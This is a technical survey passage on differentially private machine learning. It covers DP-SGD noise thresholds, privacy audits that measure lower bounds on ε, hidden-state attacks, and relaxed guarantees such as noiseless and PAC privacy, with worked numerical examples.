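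Experiments at ε = 4 support this caution. In *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026), DP-SGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 37.0% and 39.7% at every batch size tested. DP-Muon, which gives every direction in a noisy update matrix similar weight, was 3 to 5 points less accurate than DP-SGD at batch sizes up to 1,024 but reached 48.7% at 4,096. The gain from large batches therefore depends on the optimiser as well. On the harder CIFAR-100, DP-SGD's accuracy peaked at 29.3% with a batch size of 2,048 and fell to 21.6% at 8,192.

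VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained privately from the start, is at the other end of the scale. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) reports σ = 0.614, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and 100,000 updates, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, which would make about 24,500 batches per epoch and put the threshold at 0.22. The actual noise multiplier was nearly three times that. A developer aiming for a small ε already uses noise well above the threshold, so the theorem doesn't determine the noise at this scale.

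VaultGemma's huge batches make σ = 0.614 tolerable. The noise in each coordinate of its averaged gradient has a standard deviation of about 0.0000012C, compared with 0.0023C for ResNet-18 at batch size 128. The averaged gradient can't be longer than C, while the noise vector across all parameters (about 11 million in ResNet-18) has a typical length of 0.04C in VaultGemma and 7.5C in ResNet-18.

VaultGemma was still less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. It correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in the TriviaQA benchmark, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, though Gemma 3 1B also has a newer design. Sinha and colleagues found VaultGemma comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. They call large batches "a necessity for good performance in private training", and their batches required 2,048 of Google's TPU chips.

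### How many rounds are enough?

Van Dijk and Ertan instead proved when training with random allocation is private. Their theorem guarantees that after one epoch the trade-off curve is never more than δ below that of random guessing, so no attacker's advantage exceeds δ. Because ε is set to 0, this δ measures the total leakage, unlike the tiny δ that usually accompanies an ε.

The argument starts from the attacker's best test, which averages M likelihood ratios. Without the target, each ratio has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1. The average of many such ratios stays close to 1, so it gives the attacker almost no evidence either way. To get a guarantee for finite M, the proof uses the Berry–Esseen theorem, a standard bound on how far the distribution of such an average can be from normal.

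At σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem as stated requires about 1.14 million rounds. Replacing a simplified term in the bound with its exact value reduces this to 430,000. The requirement is very sensitive to the noise. With the exact value, it falls to 59,100 rounds at σ = 2 and rises to 1.57 billion at σ = 0.5.

Most of this requirement comes from the method of proof. Under the large-M approximation given earlier for random allocation, 430,000 rounds at σ = 1 leak about 0.0008 instead of 0.01, and about 2,700 rounds would be enough to limit the leakage to 0.01. The theorem also requires σ to be at least √(3/ln M), about 2.4 times the threshold below which privacy fails. When σ is between that threshold and √(3/ln M), neither closed-form result applies, so a developer has to use a numerical accountant.

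A total leakage bound of 0.01 still allows an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% to find 1.1% of members, eleven times what guessing would achieve. The Gaussian noise doesn't leak in this way, but the bound alone doesn't rule it out.

The accuracy side of the calculation is even weaker, because Van Dijk and Ertan trained no models. They treat the noise as manageable if its standard deviation in each coordinate of the averaged gradient is at most 0.1, with C = 1, which allows batches of ten records and a dataset of 11.4 million. Relative to C, this limit is 44 times the noise at which ResNet-18 lost half its accuracy. Reducing the noise even to the ResNet-18 level would take batches of about 440 records and, with 1.14 million rounds, a dataset of 500 million.

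The required number of rounds per epoch, M, rises quickly with additional epochs, because the proof adds the leakage from each epoch and M grows as 1/δ². Keeping the total leakage at 0.01 takes about 18 million rounds per epoch for four epochs and 11 billion for a hundred. The same paper proves that for large M the leakage grows only with the square root of the number of epochs, but without an explicit error bound this result doesn't provide a usable guarantee. For now, the paper recommends single-epoch training, which suits federated learning, where a device may contribute only once.

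### Which demand causes the cost?

Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the worst-case attacker, not to DP-SGD itself, and ask whether that attacker is too strong. They argue that the batching method can't be responsible because shuffling and Poisson sampling hit the same threshold. However, both of their theorems use the same attacker. To find out how much noise an assumption about the attacker adds, one would have to relax it and recalculate the noise required for the same leakage target. Three demands could be responsible for the limit.

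The attacker's knowledge of the other records is the easiest assumption to assess. The threshold would be the same if the attacker didn't have the partial sums, because the attack doesn't need them when all the other gradients are zero. On ordinary data, the other gradients may well hide the target, but the theorem doesn't measure how much.

This attack relies heavily on seeing every update, because it needs M separate scores. In the hidden-state setting, the attacker sees only the final model. Suppose also that all the other gradients are zero, the target's gradient doesn't depend on the parameters, and the learning rate is constant. The final model then reveals only the sum of the updates, in which the noise from all M rounds covers a single contribution from the target. With 390 rounds and σ = 0.29, the attacker's greatest advantage drops from at least 0.44 to 0.07. This simple case shows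 that protection in the hidden-state setting could require much less noise and reduce accuracy much less, but it isn't a general guarantee. In a neural network, later gradients depend on earlier updates and can carry more evidence into the final model. The theorem assumes that the attacker sees every update, so it can't establish how much of the added noise and lost accuracy in real training is due to that assumption.

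The third demand is that the guarantee hold for every possible record, including one whose gradient has length C when it is used. The proof does allow a comparison here. If a record's gradient reaches only a fraction r of C, the shift is r/σ, and the same argument gives a threshold of r/√(2 ln M). At r = 0.2, the CIFAR-10 threshold falls from 0.29 to 0.06. How many records benefit depends on C, because clipping shortens every longer gradient to length C, so the worst case may be common when C is small. The theorem doesn't establish how common it is in any real dataset. DP-SGD adds the same noise however long the gradients are, so a developer who has to protect one record at full length accepts the accuracy loss even if a fifth of the noise would have protected all the others.

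## What do attacks achieve when this knowledge is granted or withheld?

Researchers run privacy audits to measure how much an attack would learn from an ordinary model, which a theorem about the worst possible record doesn't show. They train a model many times with and without a target record and count how often an attack correctly guesses whether the record was included. An audit can vary what the attacker knows about the other records, which models the attacker sees, and how much of the training data the attacker controls. Most published audits vary only the last two, so they give limited evidence about how much knowing the other records helps.

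### From error rates to a lower bound on ε

Differential privacy at level ε limits how accurate an attack can be, so an attack that beats the limit for some ε proves that the true value is higher. With TPR for the true positive rate, the two inequalities that define the limit rearrange to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR) and ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR).

The auditor takes the larger of the two. The rates come from a finite number of trials, so the auditor first replaces each with the least favourable value in its Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions.

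In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a guarantee of ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and guessed that the target was present whenever the model's loss on it was low. The calculation below assumes 1,000 trials with the target and 1,000 without, which matches the limits they report.

| | Observed | Limit of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2 in 1,000 (0.2%) | At most 0.72% |
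| True positives | 17 in 1,000 (1.7%) | At least 0.99% |

The first inequality gives ε ≥ ln((0.0099 − 0.00001)/0.0072), or about 0.32, and the second gives a lower bound near zero. Nasr and colleagues report 0.31. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

Without the confidence interval, the same rates would give ε ≈ 2.1. If the rates had stayed the same over 100,000 trials of each kind, the lower bound would have been about 1.95. Much of the gap between 0.31 and 4 is therefore due to the number of trials rather than the weakness of the attack. With 1,000 trials of each kind, even an attack that made no errors could not give a lower bound above ε = 5.60.

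### Six attackers with the same knowledge

Nasr and colleagues audited DP-SGD against six attackers of increasing power on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shopping histories).

| Attacker | What it sees | What it controls | Change from the row above | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The final model's loss on the target | Nothing | – | 0.31 of 4 (CIFAR-10) |
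| Static poisoning | The final model's loss on the target | The target record | Control | Higher than with API access on all three datasets |
| Intermediate poisoning | Every intermediate model | The target record | View of models | 0.25 of 2 (Purchase) |
| Adaptive poisoning | Every intermediate model | A new target record at each step | Control | 0.37 of 2 (Purchase) |
| Gradient attack | Every intermediate model | The target's gradient | Control | 0.3 of 1 |
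| Dataset attack | Every intermediate model | The target's gradient and all the other records | Control | 3.6 of 4 |

None of these steps changes the attacker's knowledge of the other records. All six attackers receive both candidate datasets, although the weaker ones make little use of them. The API attacker could run the same loss test without knowing any other record. The results therefore can't show how much protection a record gains when the attacker doesn't know the rest of the data.

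Only intermediate poisoning changes which models the attacker sees, and it did just slightly better than static poisoning. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the final model leaks almost as much as the whole sequence. But their attacker used only the average or maximum of the target's loss over the intermediate models, and did not subtract the other records' gradients from each update, which the full sequence makes possible.

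In the gradient attack, the attacker doesn't use the target's content. Instead, they find the parameters that change least during training, add a pattern of small positive and negative values with a total length of C to those parameters' gradients, and look for the pattern in the updates. In the dataset attack, the attacker also chooses the other records so that the initial model already labels them perfectly, which makes their gradients practically zero. Controlling the data this way has the same effect as perfectly subtracting the other records' gradients.

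The jump to 3.6 is also partly due to the number of trials. Nasr and colleagues ran the dataset attack a million times and the other five attacks 1,000 times each. For a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 4, the best possible attack would typically prove only about ε = 1.25 with 1,000 trials of each kind, and about 3.1 with a million. Those figures don't transfer exactly to DP-SGD with random batches, but they suggest that the other five audits could not have come close to 4. The paper calls the improvement from the artificial dataset significant when reporting it but marginal in the conclusion.

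### Near-tight audits on ordinary data

Two years later, in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) came close to the theoretical ε without an artificial dataset. Their attacker still inserted gradients and saw every intermediate model, but it did not control the other records, the batches or the training settings. They audited each step and used composition to combine the results into a bound for the whole run. The audits also exposed bugs in private training code that earlier methods had missed.

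Part of the improvement came from assuming the shape of the trade-off curve. If the curve is Gaussian, a single pair of error rates determines μ, and μ determines ε at any δ. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 0.92. If an attacker's cut-off makes both error rates 32%, the inequalities for ε give a lower bound of only 0.74 on ε, however many trials the auditor runs. With the Gaussian formula, 1,000 trials of each kind give μ ≥ 0.76 after allowing for sampling error, which corresponds to ε ≥ 3.2. This higher bound depends on the curve having roughly the assumed shape.

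In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski further reduced the computation needed for an audit by independently including or excluding many records in a single run, so that each record serves as a separate trial.

The attacker no longer needed to neutralise the other records because large networks spread ordinary gradients over so many parameters that each one receives little, as Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) explain in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. If a gradient of length C is spread evenly over 11 million parameters, each parameter gets about 0.0003C. Even 128 such gradients pointing the same way add up to only 0.04C on any one parameter, while a crafted gradient can put its full length C on that parameter. An attacker who controls the gradient can therefore do without most of the knowledge needed to subtract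 the other records' gradients.

Real records rarely produce such gradients, and the other records can still partly hide a gradient concentrated on one coordinate, as they did in Xiang and colleagues' audits, described earlier. But attackers don't always need to edit gradients to get concentrated ones. Cebere and colleagues cite work by Feng and Tramèr, who designed a network and starting parameters that make a suitable input produce a nearly concentrated gradient throughout training.

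Starting parameters matter in other audits too. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) gave the attacker no intermediate models but started training from the worst parameters the auditors could craft, which the privacy proof permits. With a guarantee of ε = 10 and 1,000 training records, the auditors measured an ε of 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. In 2021, the API attacker had done hardly better than chance on MNIST. The newer attacker had much more help, but the comparison shows how much the measured ε can change while the training algorithm stays the same.

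### When hiding the intermediate models helps

Publishing only the final model should make attacks harder, because each later training step adds noise that could hide a record's contribution. Theorists have proved that this happens for certain convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. These proofs don't cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex.

Cebere and colleagues tested what a well-designed attack could achieve in this hidden-state setting. Their attacker chooses a sequence of gradients before training, usually putting the full length C on the same parameter each time. After training, it compares that parameter's final and starting values. The attacker knows the other records and the batches, which removes the protection of random sampling and isolates the effect of hiding the models.

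When every step used the crafted gradient, the attack reached the full theoretical ε on two image-recognition networks. When the target contributes the same gradient at every step, as in Xiang and colleagues' full-batch audits, the sum of the updates contains all the evidence about the target. So μ is √T/σ whether or not the attacker sees the intermediate models.

On a network with only 68 parameters, choosing a parameter at random no longer worked well enough, because the other records' gradients interfered. The attacker recovered almost the full ε by simulating the training and picking the parameter that moved least. Knowing the other records helped here even though the attacker couldn't subtract their gradients at each step.

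The attack no longer reached the theoretical ε when the crafted gradient appeared only in every 5th or 25th step, and the shortfall grew as the gaps between those steps grew. If the other steps contribute only noise to the chosen parameter, using the crafted gradient in one step out of k reduces μ by a factor of √k. At k = 25, the attacker has a fifth of the μ that using it at every step would provide.

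That calculation assumes the target doesn't affect later gradients. Cebere and colleagues removed this assumption by letting the attacker design the loss as well. If the target can appear only in the first step, the attacker can choose a loss that makes all the other records push the parameter one way in later steps when it is above C/2 and the opposite way when it is below. The models trained with and without the target then tend to drift apart, and the later noise can't easily bring them back together.

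With σ = 1, an attacker who sees the first step can have an advantage of 0.38. After 25 steps with constant gradients, the accumulated noise would reduce this to 0.08. The designed loss can preserve the original difference if the batch is large enough relative to the noise, because a larger batch has more effect on the model. With small batches and a lot of noise, some of the evidence disappeared, but the measured ε levelled off above zero, whereas under constant gradients it would have kept falling towards zero. Hiding the models may therefore help a network trained with small batches, though less than in the convex case.

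Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a loss that stores the evidence from every step in the final model:

1. Read the new noisy value and the running total of evidence from the current parameter.
2. Calculate how strongly the new value suggests that the target was in the last batch.
3. Add this to the total, which occupies the higher digits of the parameter, where ordinary noise rarely reaches.
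4. Erase the old noisy value and continue training.

Clipping prevents any single record from making such a large change, so the construction spreads it over many records. Annamalai used a dataset of 10 billion zeros, with or without a single 1. With 10,000 runs per audit, the final value alone was enough to recover the full theoretical ε at every level tested, from 1 to 10.

This rules out a general theorem that hiding intermediate models always improves the guarantee, but Annamalai leaves open whether such a theorem holds for the losses people use. Cebere and colleagues add that the construction implicitly needs the batch to be large relative to the noise, and so doesn't cover the case in which they found evidence that hiding intermediate models helps.

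### A heuristic for the final model

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, estimate the benefit for ordinary training by pretending that the loss is linear. Each record's gradient then stays the same throughout training, so the final model depends only on the sum of the gradients and the noise. With Poisson sampling at rate q, an attacker has to distinguish

N(0, σ²T) from Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T).

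The binomial term counts how many times the target was used. Because both distributions are explicit, existing software can calculate ε without training a model.

For long runs with small q, the heuristic gives approximately μ = q√T/σ. If the attacker sees every step, μ is instead q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), which is the large-M formula from earlier in a different form. Hiding the intermediate models therefore lowers μ by 6% at σ = 2, 24% at σ = 1 and 73% at σ = 0.5. The reduction is larger at low noise because a single update can then reveal the target clearly, and an attacker who sees only the sum can't examine updates individually.

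Steinke and colleagues compared the heuristic with audits of an image classifier and of Gemma 2, a Google language model that they fine-tuned on conversations. The standard ε assumes that the attacker sees every training step.

| Training task | Batch size | Standard ε | Heuristic ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
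| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

When the batch size for Gemma 2 was cut to a quarter, the standard ε more than tripled, but the measured ε barely changed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 78% and 80%. Steinke and colleagues therefore question the usual advice to train privately with very large batches. Their argument is strong if the attacker has only the final model and known attacks, but a developer who needs a proven ε still has to use the standard figure.

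The audits also suggest how much the other records matter to the attacker. When all the other gradients were zero, a crafted gradient revealed almost as much as the heuristic predicted, except in very short runs. With real CIFAR-10 images as the other records, the same kind of attack revealed far less. An attacker who has only the final model can't reproduce the intermediate gradients and subtract them, even with a full copy of the other records. In this setting, testing the loss on a mislabelled image worked better than the crafted gradient, whereas earlier audits with access to every step had found the opposite.

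The heuristic can underestimate the true ε. Steinke and colleagues found a simple quadratic example with three steps, q = 0.1 and σ = 1, in which the true ε is at least 2.274 and the heuristic gives 2.222. Across the wider range of quadratic examples they tried, the true ε exceeded the heuristic by at most about 3%. They also built a malicious dataset and a non-linear model that stores every step in its parameters, which let their attack on the final model reach the full standard ε. They consider such cases too contrived to arise in realistic training.

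### Auditing a substitution

In the audits so far, attackers try to tell whether a record was used. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan and colleagues instead audited attackers who try to tell which of two versions of a record the developer used. Their strongest audit gives the two versions gradients of length C in opposite directions and sets all other gradients to zero. If the record is used k times in T steps, the noisy gradients add up to a total centred on kC for one version and −kC for the other, with noise of standard deviation σC√T. The centres are 2kC apart, twice as far as when the record is either used or left out.

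For a Gaussian mechanism, doubling the distance doubles μ. If ε = 4 under add/remove at δ = 10⁻⁵, then μ rises from 0.92 to 1.84, and ε under substitution is about 9.0 at the same δ. A conversion that holds for any algorithm gives ε = 8 but multiplies δ by 1 + e⁴, or about 56. Because ε is larger under substitution, Pradhan and colleagues could measure more leakage than the add/remove figure permits without breaking the substitution guarantee.

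Pradhan and colleagues also tested attackers who can't edit gradients and see only the final model. These attackers pair a real record with an artificial input, a mislabelled copy or another natural record whose gradient points as close to the opposite direction as possible. They compare the final model's scores for the two versions. The pairing changes what the attacker wants to learn, so it can raise the measured ε without any extra knowledge of the other records.

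### Reconstructing the missing record

An attacker who has every other record may also try to recover the missing one without two versions to choose from. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes studied this attack in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022). For some simple models trained without differential privacy, the attacker can solve for the record exactly.

In logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of features, an attacker who knows every other record can calculate the missing one from the final parameters. Training stops where the gradients of all the records, plus the gradient of any known penalty on large weights, add up to zero. The target's gradient is therefore minus the sum of the other terms, which the attacker can calculate. For a record with features x, label y and predicted probability p, the gradient is (p − y)x for the weights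 and p − y for the intercept. If these are (0.6, −0.2) and 0.4, dividing the first by the second gives x = (1.5, −0.5). The label must be 0, because p − y is positive.

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained many models, each on the known records plus one stand-in for the target. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the stand-in from a model's parameters. This network could recover recognisable images when applied to target classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Differentially private training stopped the attack even at values of ε large enough that the training reduced accuracy only slightly.

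How well any reconstruction can do against private training depends on what the attacker already believed about the target. Let κ be the best chance of guessing the record closely enough without seeing the model. If training left the target out, the model would contain no information about it, and the chance of success would still be at most κ. Putting the record back can raise this chance only as far as the trade-off curve allows. For a Gaussian curve, the limit is

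1 − G_μ(κ) = Φ(μ + Φ⁻¹(κ)).

| Chance of success without the model | Limit at μ = 0.92 (ε = 4) | Limit at μ = 1.67 (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 82% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.0% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| 1 in a million | 0.006% | 0.1% |

An attacker choosing between two equally likely labels could be right up to 82% of the time at ε = 4, and reaches this limit exactly if the labels give opposite gradients of length C. An attacker with a million equally likely candidates would almost always fail at the same ε. Both attackers know all the other records and differ only in what they know about the target.

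Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle derived a bound of this kind for DP-SGD in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023). They also built an attack that picks the candidate whose gradients best match the noisy updates, and its success rate came close to the bound. Two training runs with the same ε could differ considerably in how easily an attacker could reconstruct a record, because ε at one δ doesn't determine the whole trade-off curve.

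### When an audit finds almost nothing

A high audit result means that, apart from the small chance allowed by the confidence interval, the training procedure leaks at least that much in the setting tested. If the result exceeds the stated ε, the proof or the code is wrong, as in Wang and colleagues' audits of faulty divisors. A low result could mean that little leaks, that the attack is poor or that there were too few trials.

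Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, show how wide this ambiguity can be. They added a filter to DP-SGD that scores each record during training and leaves out those that look like outliers. Canaries are often mislabelled or unlike the other data, so the filter tends to remove them. Existing audits then measured an ε close to zero, and the model lost almost no accuracy.

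The proven ε stayed the same as for ordinary DP-SGD. A filter could weaken this guarantee if adding one record changed which others it removed. Modi and colleagues prevent this by scoring each record using only that record and the privately trained model, so two datasets that differ in one record still differ in at most one after filtering.

Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either the filtered algorithm leaks less than the proof allows or current audits miss some of the leakage. The filter could hide leakage from an audit. If an audit inserts a strange record and finds no trace of it, this shows that the filter catches strange records, but the model may still have learned from ordinary-looking ones. Modi and colleagues designed canaries to get past the filter and still measured less leakage than without it. They also checked whether filtering exposed the remaining records and found nothing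 comparable to the leakage from a canary in unfiltered training. These results make it more plausible that the algorithm leaks less than the proof allows, but they cover only the attacks that someone has thought of.

Modi and colleagues say the filter may be weak against attackers who can insert gradients directly. They point out that a developer can often rule out such attackers by computing all the gradients itself and keeping the intermediate models private. A low audit result for the final model depends on those conditions. If the developer later publishes the intermediate models, the result no longer measures what an attacker can do, but the proven ε still applies.

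## How much safer is a record if the attacker does not know the others?

Suppose a batch contains the target and 256 other records, and the attacker knows only the general statistics of those others. Each one's contribution along the direction of the target's gradient has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the contributions vary independently, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √256 = 1.6. The attacker can subtract the sum's average but not its variation.

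With C = σ = 1, the strong adversary looks for a shift of 1 in noise with a standard deviation of 1. The outsider looks for the same shift in variation with a total standard deviation of √(1² + 1.6²) = 1.89. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls from 1 to 0.53, and the greatest possible advantage falls from 0.38 to 0.21. To limit the strong adversary's advantage to 0.21, the developer would have to raise σ from 1 to 1.89.

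Ignorance helps most when there is little added noise. At σ = 5 the same 256 records raise the total variation only from 5 to 5.25, and the outsider does almost as well as the strong adversary. Partial knowledge gives the advantages in between:

| Other records the attacker knows | Variation left in the sum | Signal-to-noise ratio at σ = 1 | Greatest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
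| 128 | 1.13 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 240 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| All 256 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |

Records that the attacker planted count as known.

This calculation assumes that the records vary independently, that their sum is roughly Gaussian and that the attacker sees only one round, and any of these assumptions can be false.

Suppose half of each record's variance comes from something all 256 share, such as the hospital that supplied them. Shared variation doesn't average out, so it gives the sum a standard deviation of about 18 and seems to hide the target almost completely. An attacker who learns which hospital it was can subtract the shared variation, which leaves a standard deviation of 1.13.

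The Gaussian assumption fails if each of the other records contributes −1 with probability 0.5%, +1 with probability 0.5%, and 0 otherwise. Each contribution still has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the sum still has one of 1.6, but the sum is always a whole number. If the target contributes 0.5 and σ is 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives an advantage of 0.12, but an attacker who checks whether the released value is closer to a whole number or to a midpoint between two gets 0.98. At σ = 1, the noise would hide whether the sum was a whole number, so the formula is least reliable when a developer relies on the other records in place of added noise.

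Further rounds reuse the same records, which can help the outsider. Suppose every batch is the whole dataset and the others' gradients never change, while the target's gradient has length 1 for ten rounds and then drops to zero because the model has learned the record. From the first ten rounds alone, the outsider's advantage is at most 0.24, because averaging reduces the added noise but not the uncertainty about the sum of the others' gradients. After ten more rounds without the target's contribution, the outsider can estimate that sum, subtract it, and reach an advantage of 0.74, close to the strong adversary's 0.89.

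### Relying on the data's own randomness

Several definitions make the attacker's ignorance part of the guarantee. Raghav Bhaskar and colleagues proposed one in 2011 under the name noiseless privacy, following earlier work by Duan, as *Empirical Differential Privacy* (2019) recounts. It treats the dataset X as random and compares two possible values, a and b, of the target record:

Pr[M(X) ∈ S | X_i = a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ S | X_i = b] + δ.

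The inequality looks like the one in differential privacy, but here the probabilities come from the records the attacker doesn't know, and M may add no noise. *Cardinality Estimators do not Preserve Privacy* (2018) calls this change in the source of uncertainty the main difference between the two approaches.

If 10,000 other people each vote yes or no with equal probability, and the exact total including the target's vote is published, an attacker who knows none of the other votes can infer the target's with an advantage of at most 0.8%. An attacker who knows 9,900 of them can reach 8%, and one who knows all 10,000 can calculate the target's vote. *Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (2016) proves guarantees of this kind for an attacker who has compromised up to a stated fraction of the records. If that fraction is 100%, the paper's privacy definition becomes ordinary differential privacy,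 which an algorithm without noise does not satisfy.

Relying only on the data's randomness is also inflexible. *Empirical Differential Privacy* points out that these methods don't reduce the noise a developer has to add when the data have less randomness than required. *Statistical Privacy* allows a mixture, in which added noise makes up for data that are too predictable.

Differential privacy under partial knowledge extends the same idea to an attacker with some background knowledge. In *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Desfontaines separates passive attackers, who only know some of the data, from active ones, who can influence it. The inequality has to hold for every value of the known records if the attacker is active, because the attacker may have chosen them, but it can hold on average over those values if the attacker is passive.

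The distinction matters for the common safeguard of publishing a group's size only if the group has at least, say, ten members. Desfontaines shows that such thresholds can protect people against passive attackers. An active attacker, however, could add nine invented members to a group that would be empty without the target. If the group then appears in the published table, the attacker learns that the target belongs to it.

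For some tasks, a record is no safer when the attacker doesn't know the others. Websites count distinct visitors with compact summaries called cardinality estimators, which a company can merge without counting anyone twice. Adding someone who is already in the summary never changes it. An attacker who has the summary can therefore add the target without knowing anything about the other visitors, and if the summary changes, the target was absent. Desfontaines proves that accurate summaries with this merging property cannot be private even under very weak assumptions about the attacker.

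### Making the attacker uncertain on purpose

PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy usually creates the attacker's uncertainty deliberately, by training on a secret random subset of the available records. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) defines it through a game in which the developer draws a dataset from a known distribution and releases an output. The attacker knows the distribution and the algorithm, and wins by correctly guessing something specified in advance, such as whether one record was used. The algorithm is private if no attacker can win with probability above a stated limit.

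The proof relies on mutual information, which measures how much an output reduces uncertainty about the data on average. If p₀ is the best chance of winning without the output and p the chance with it, then

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ mutual information.

To set the noise, the developer runs the algorithm on many random datasets, measures how much the outputs vary, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion. The developer does not have to calculate how much one record could change the output in the worst case. An algorithm needs little noise if its output barely depends on which records it received.

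Xiao and Devadas averaged random halves of 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. A noise vector with a typical length of 0.28 kept the mutual information below 1, while a worst-case analysis required a length of 17.7, or 63 times as much. But the two amounts of noise don't give individuals the same protection. When the prior chance is 50%, the left side of the inequality cannot exceed 0.69, so a mutual information limit of 1 doesn't rule out a perfect membership attack on one particular image. If the images enter independently, that limit does keep the average advantage over all 60,000 images to about 0.6% or less. The worst-case noise limits the advantage to about 0.2% for every image.

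Later work uses much smaller limits. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, keep the model on a server and protect its answers to users' queries:

1. Form 128 random subsets of the data, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and train a model on each.
2. Secretly pick one subset, whose model will answer all the queries.
3. For each query, run all 128 models and set the noise according to how much they disagree.
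4. Add the noise to the chosen model's answer and release the most likely label.
5. Update the probability that an attacker would now assign to each subset, and use it to set the noise for the next query.

On CIFAR-10 this gives 87.8% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for a model trained on all the data without privacy. After a million queries, an attacker who knows all the images, the 128 subsets and the algorithm can identify members with at most 51.08% accuracy. Tightening the limit per query by a factor of 65,000 hardly reduced classification accuracy, because the 128 models agree on most images and the answer then needs almost no noise.

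Zhu and colleagues equate an attack success rate of 51.08% with differential privacy at ε = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The two guarantees match on average success but can differ in rare cases. The PAC bound limits mutual information to 0.00023 over a million queries. That limit alone would allow the output to expose a record completely in about one run in 3,000, whereas the matching differential privacy guarantee would limit this to about one run in 100,000. The method's Gaussian noise may not expose records that often, but the PAC bound doesn't rule it out.

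The guarantee also assumes that the attacker learns about the secret subset only from the answers. Suppose an attacker who knows the 128 subsets learns from another source whether ten particular records were used. Each fact rules out about half the remaining subsets, so usually only one would be left, and the attacker would know the membership of all 50,000 images. The developer can make this much harder by keeping the list of subsets secret, but the theorem doesn't cover outside knowledge even then. Differential privacy's guarantee for the target still holds if the attacker learns the membership of every other record.

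### Knowing the others but not the target

An attacker may instead have all the other records but not the target's exact content. Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2023) motivate *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model* with attackers who have only partial or related data. But in their formal game, the attacker can construct all the other records and is missing only the target.

This attacker can calculate what the output would be without the target but doesn't know which way the target would shift it, so it has to check whether the actual output is unusually far from that value in any direction. If only one number is released, the attacker lacks only the sign of the shift. Not knowing the sign lowers the attacker's greatest advantage from 0.11 to about 0.02 at ε = 1, but only from 0.60 to 0.45 at ε = 8, because a large shift is easy to detect in either direction.

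Kaissis and colleagues reduced the noise until this weaker attacker's error rates matched those of the strong adversary under the original noise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 67% to 81% at a nominal ε of 1. On ImageNet, at ε = 10, it rose from 46% to 48%. The smaller gain on ImageNet is consistent with hiding the sign helping less at large ε, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

With many parameters, the length of the output reveals almost nothing, as described earlier. For a million parameters and C = σ = 1, it gives the attacker an advantage of about 0.03% in one round. Kaissis and colleagues mostly ignore this protection because an attacker could design the data so that the target affects only one coordinate. Even a rough guess at the target's gradient can be enough. A guess 60 degrees away from the true gradient captures half its length and gives an advantage of 20%.

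Other researchers keep the standard guarantee and calculate what it implies for attackers with harder goals. Kulynych and colleagues show that the limit on reconstruction given in the previous section also covers re-identification and attribute inference. The limit depends only on the trade-off curve and the baseline, which is the attacker's chance of success without the output. For state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which have ε = 10.6, an analysis based only on ε and δ gives a limit of more than 99 percentage points on the rise in the attacker's success rate. The full curve lowers that limit to 52 points, whatever the attacker already believed about the missing record.

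The same calculation can reduce the noise required. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, limiting the rise in reconstruction risk to 15 points. The model reached 70% accuracy with this calculation and 52% with an older one, which required more noise for the same limit.

Kulynych and colleagues warn that developers could make a release look safer by choosing a baseline that is too low. A high baseline can also mislead. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, an attacker who always answers "healthy" is right 99.99% of the time. Identifying every ill person would raise the attacker's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so a tiny rise is weak evidence that patients are safe.

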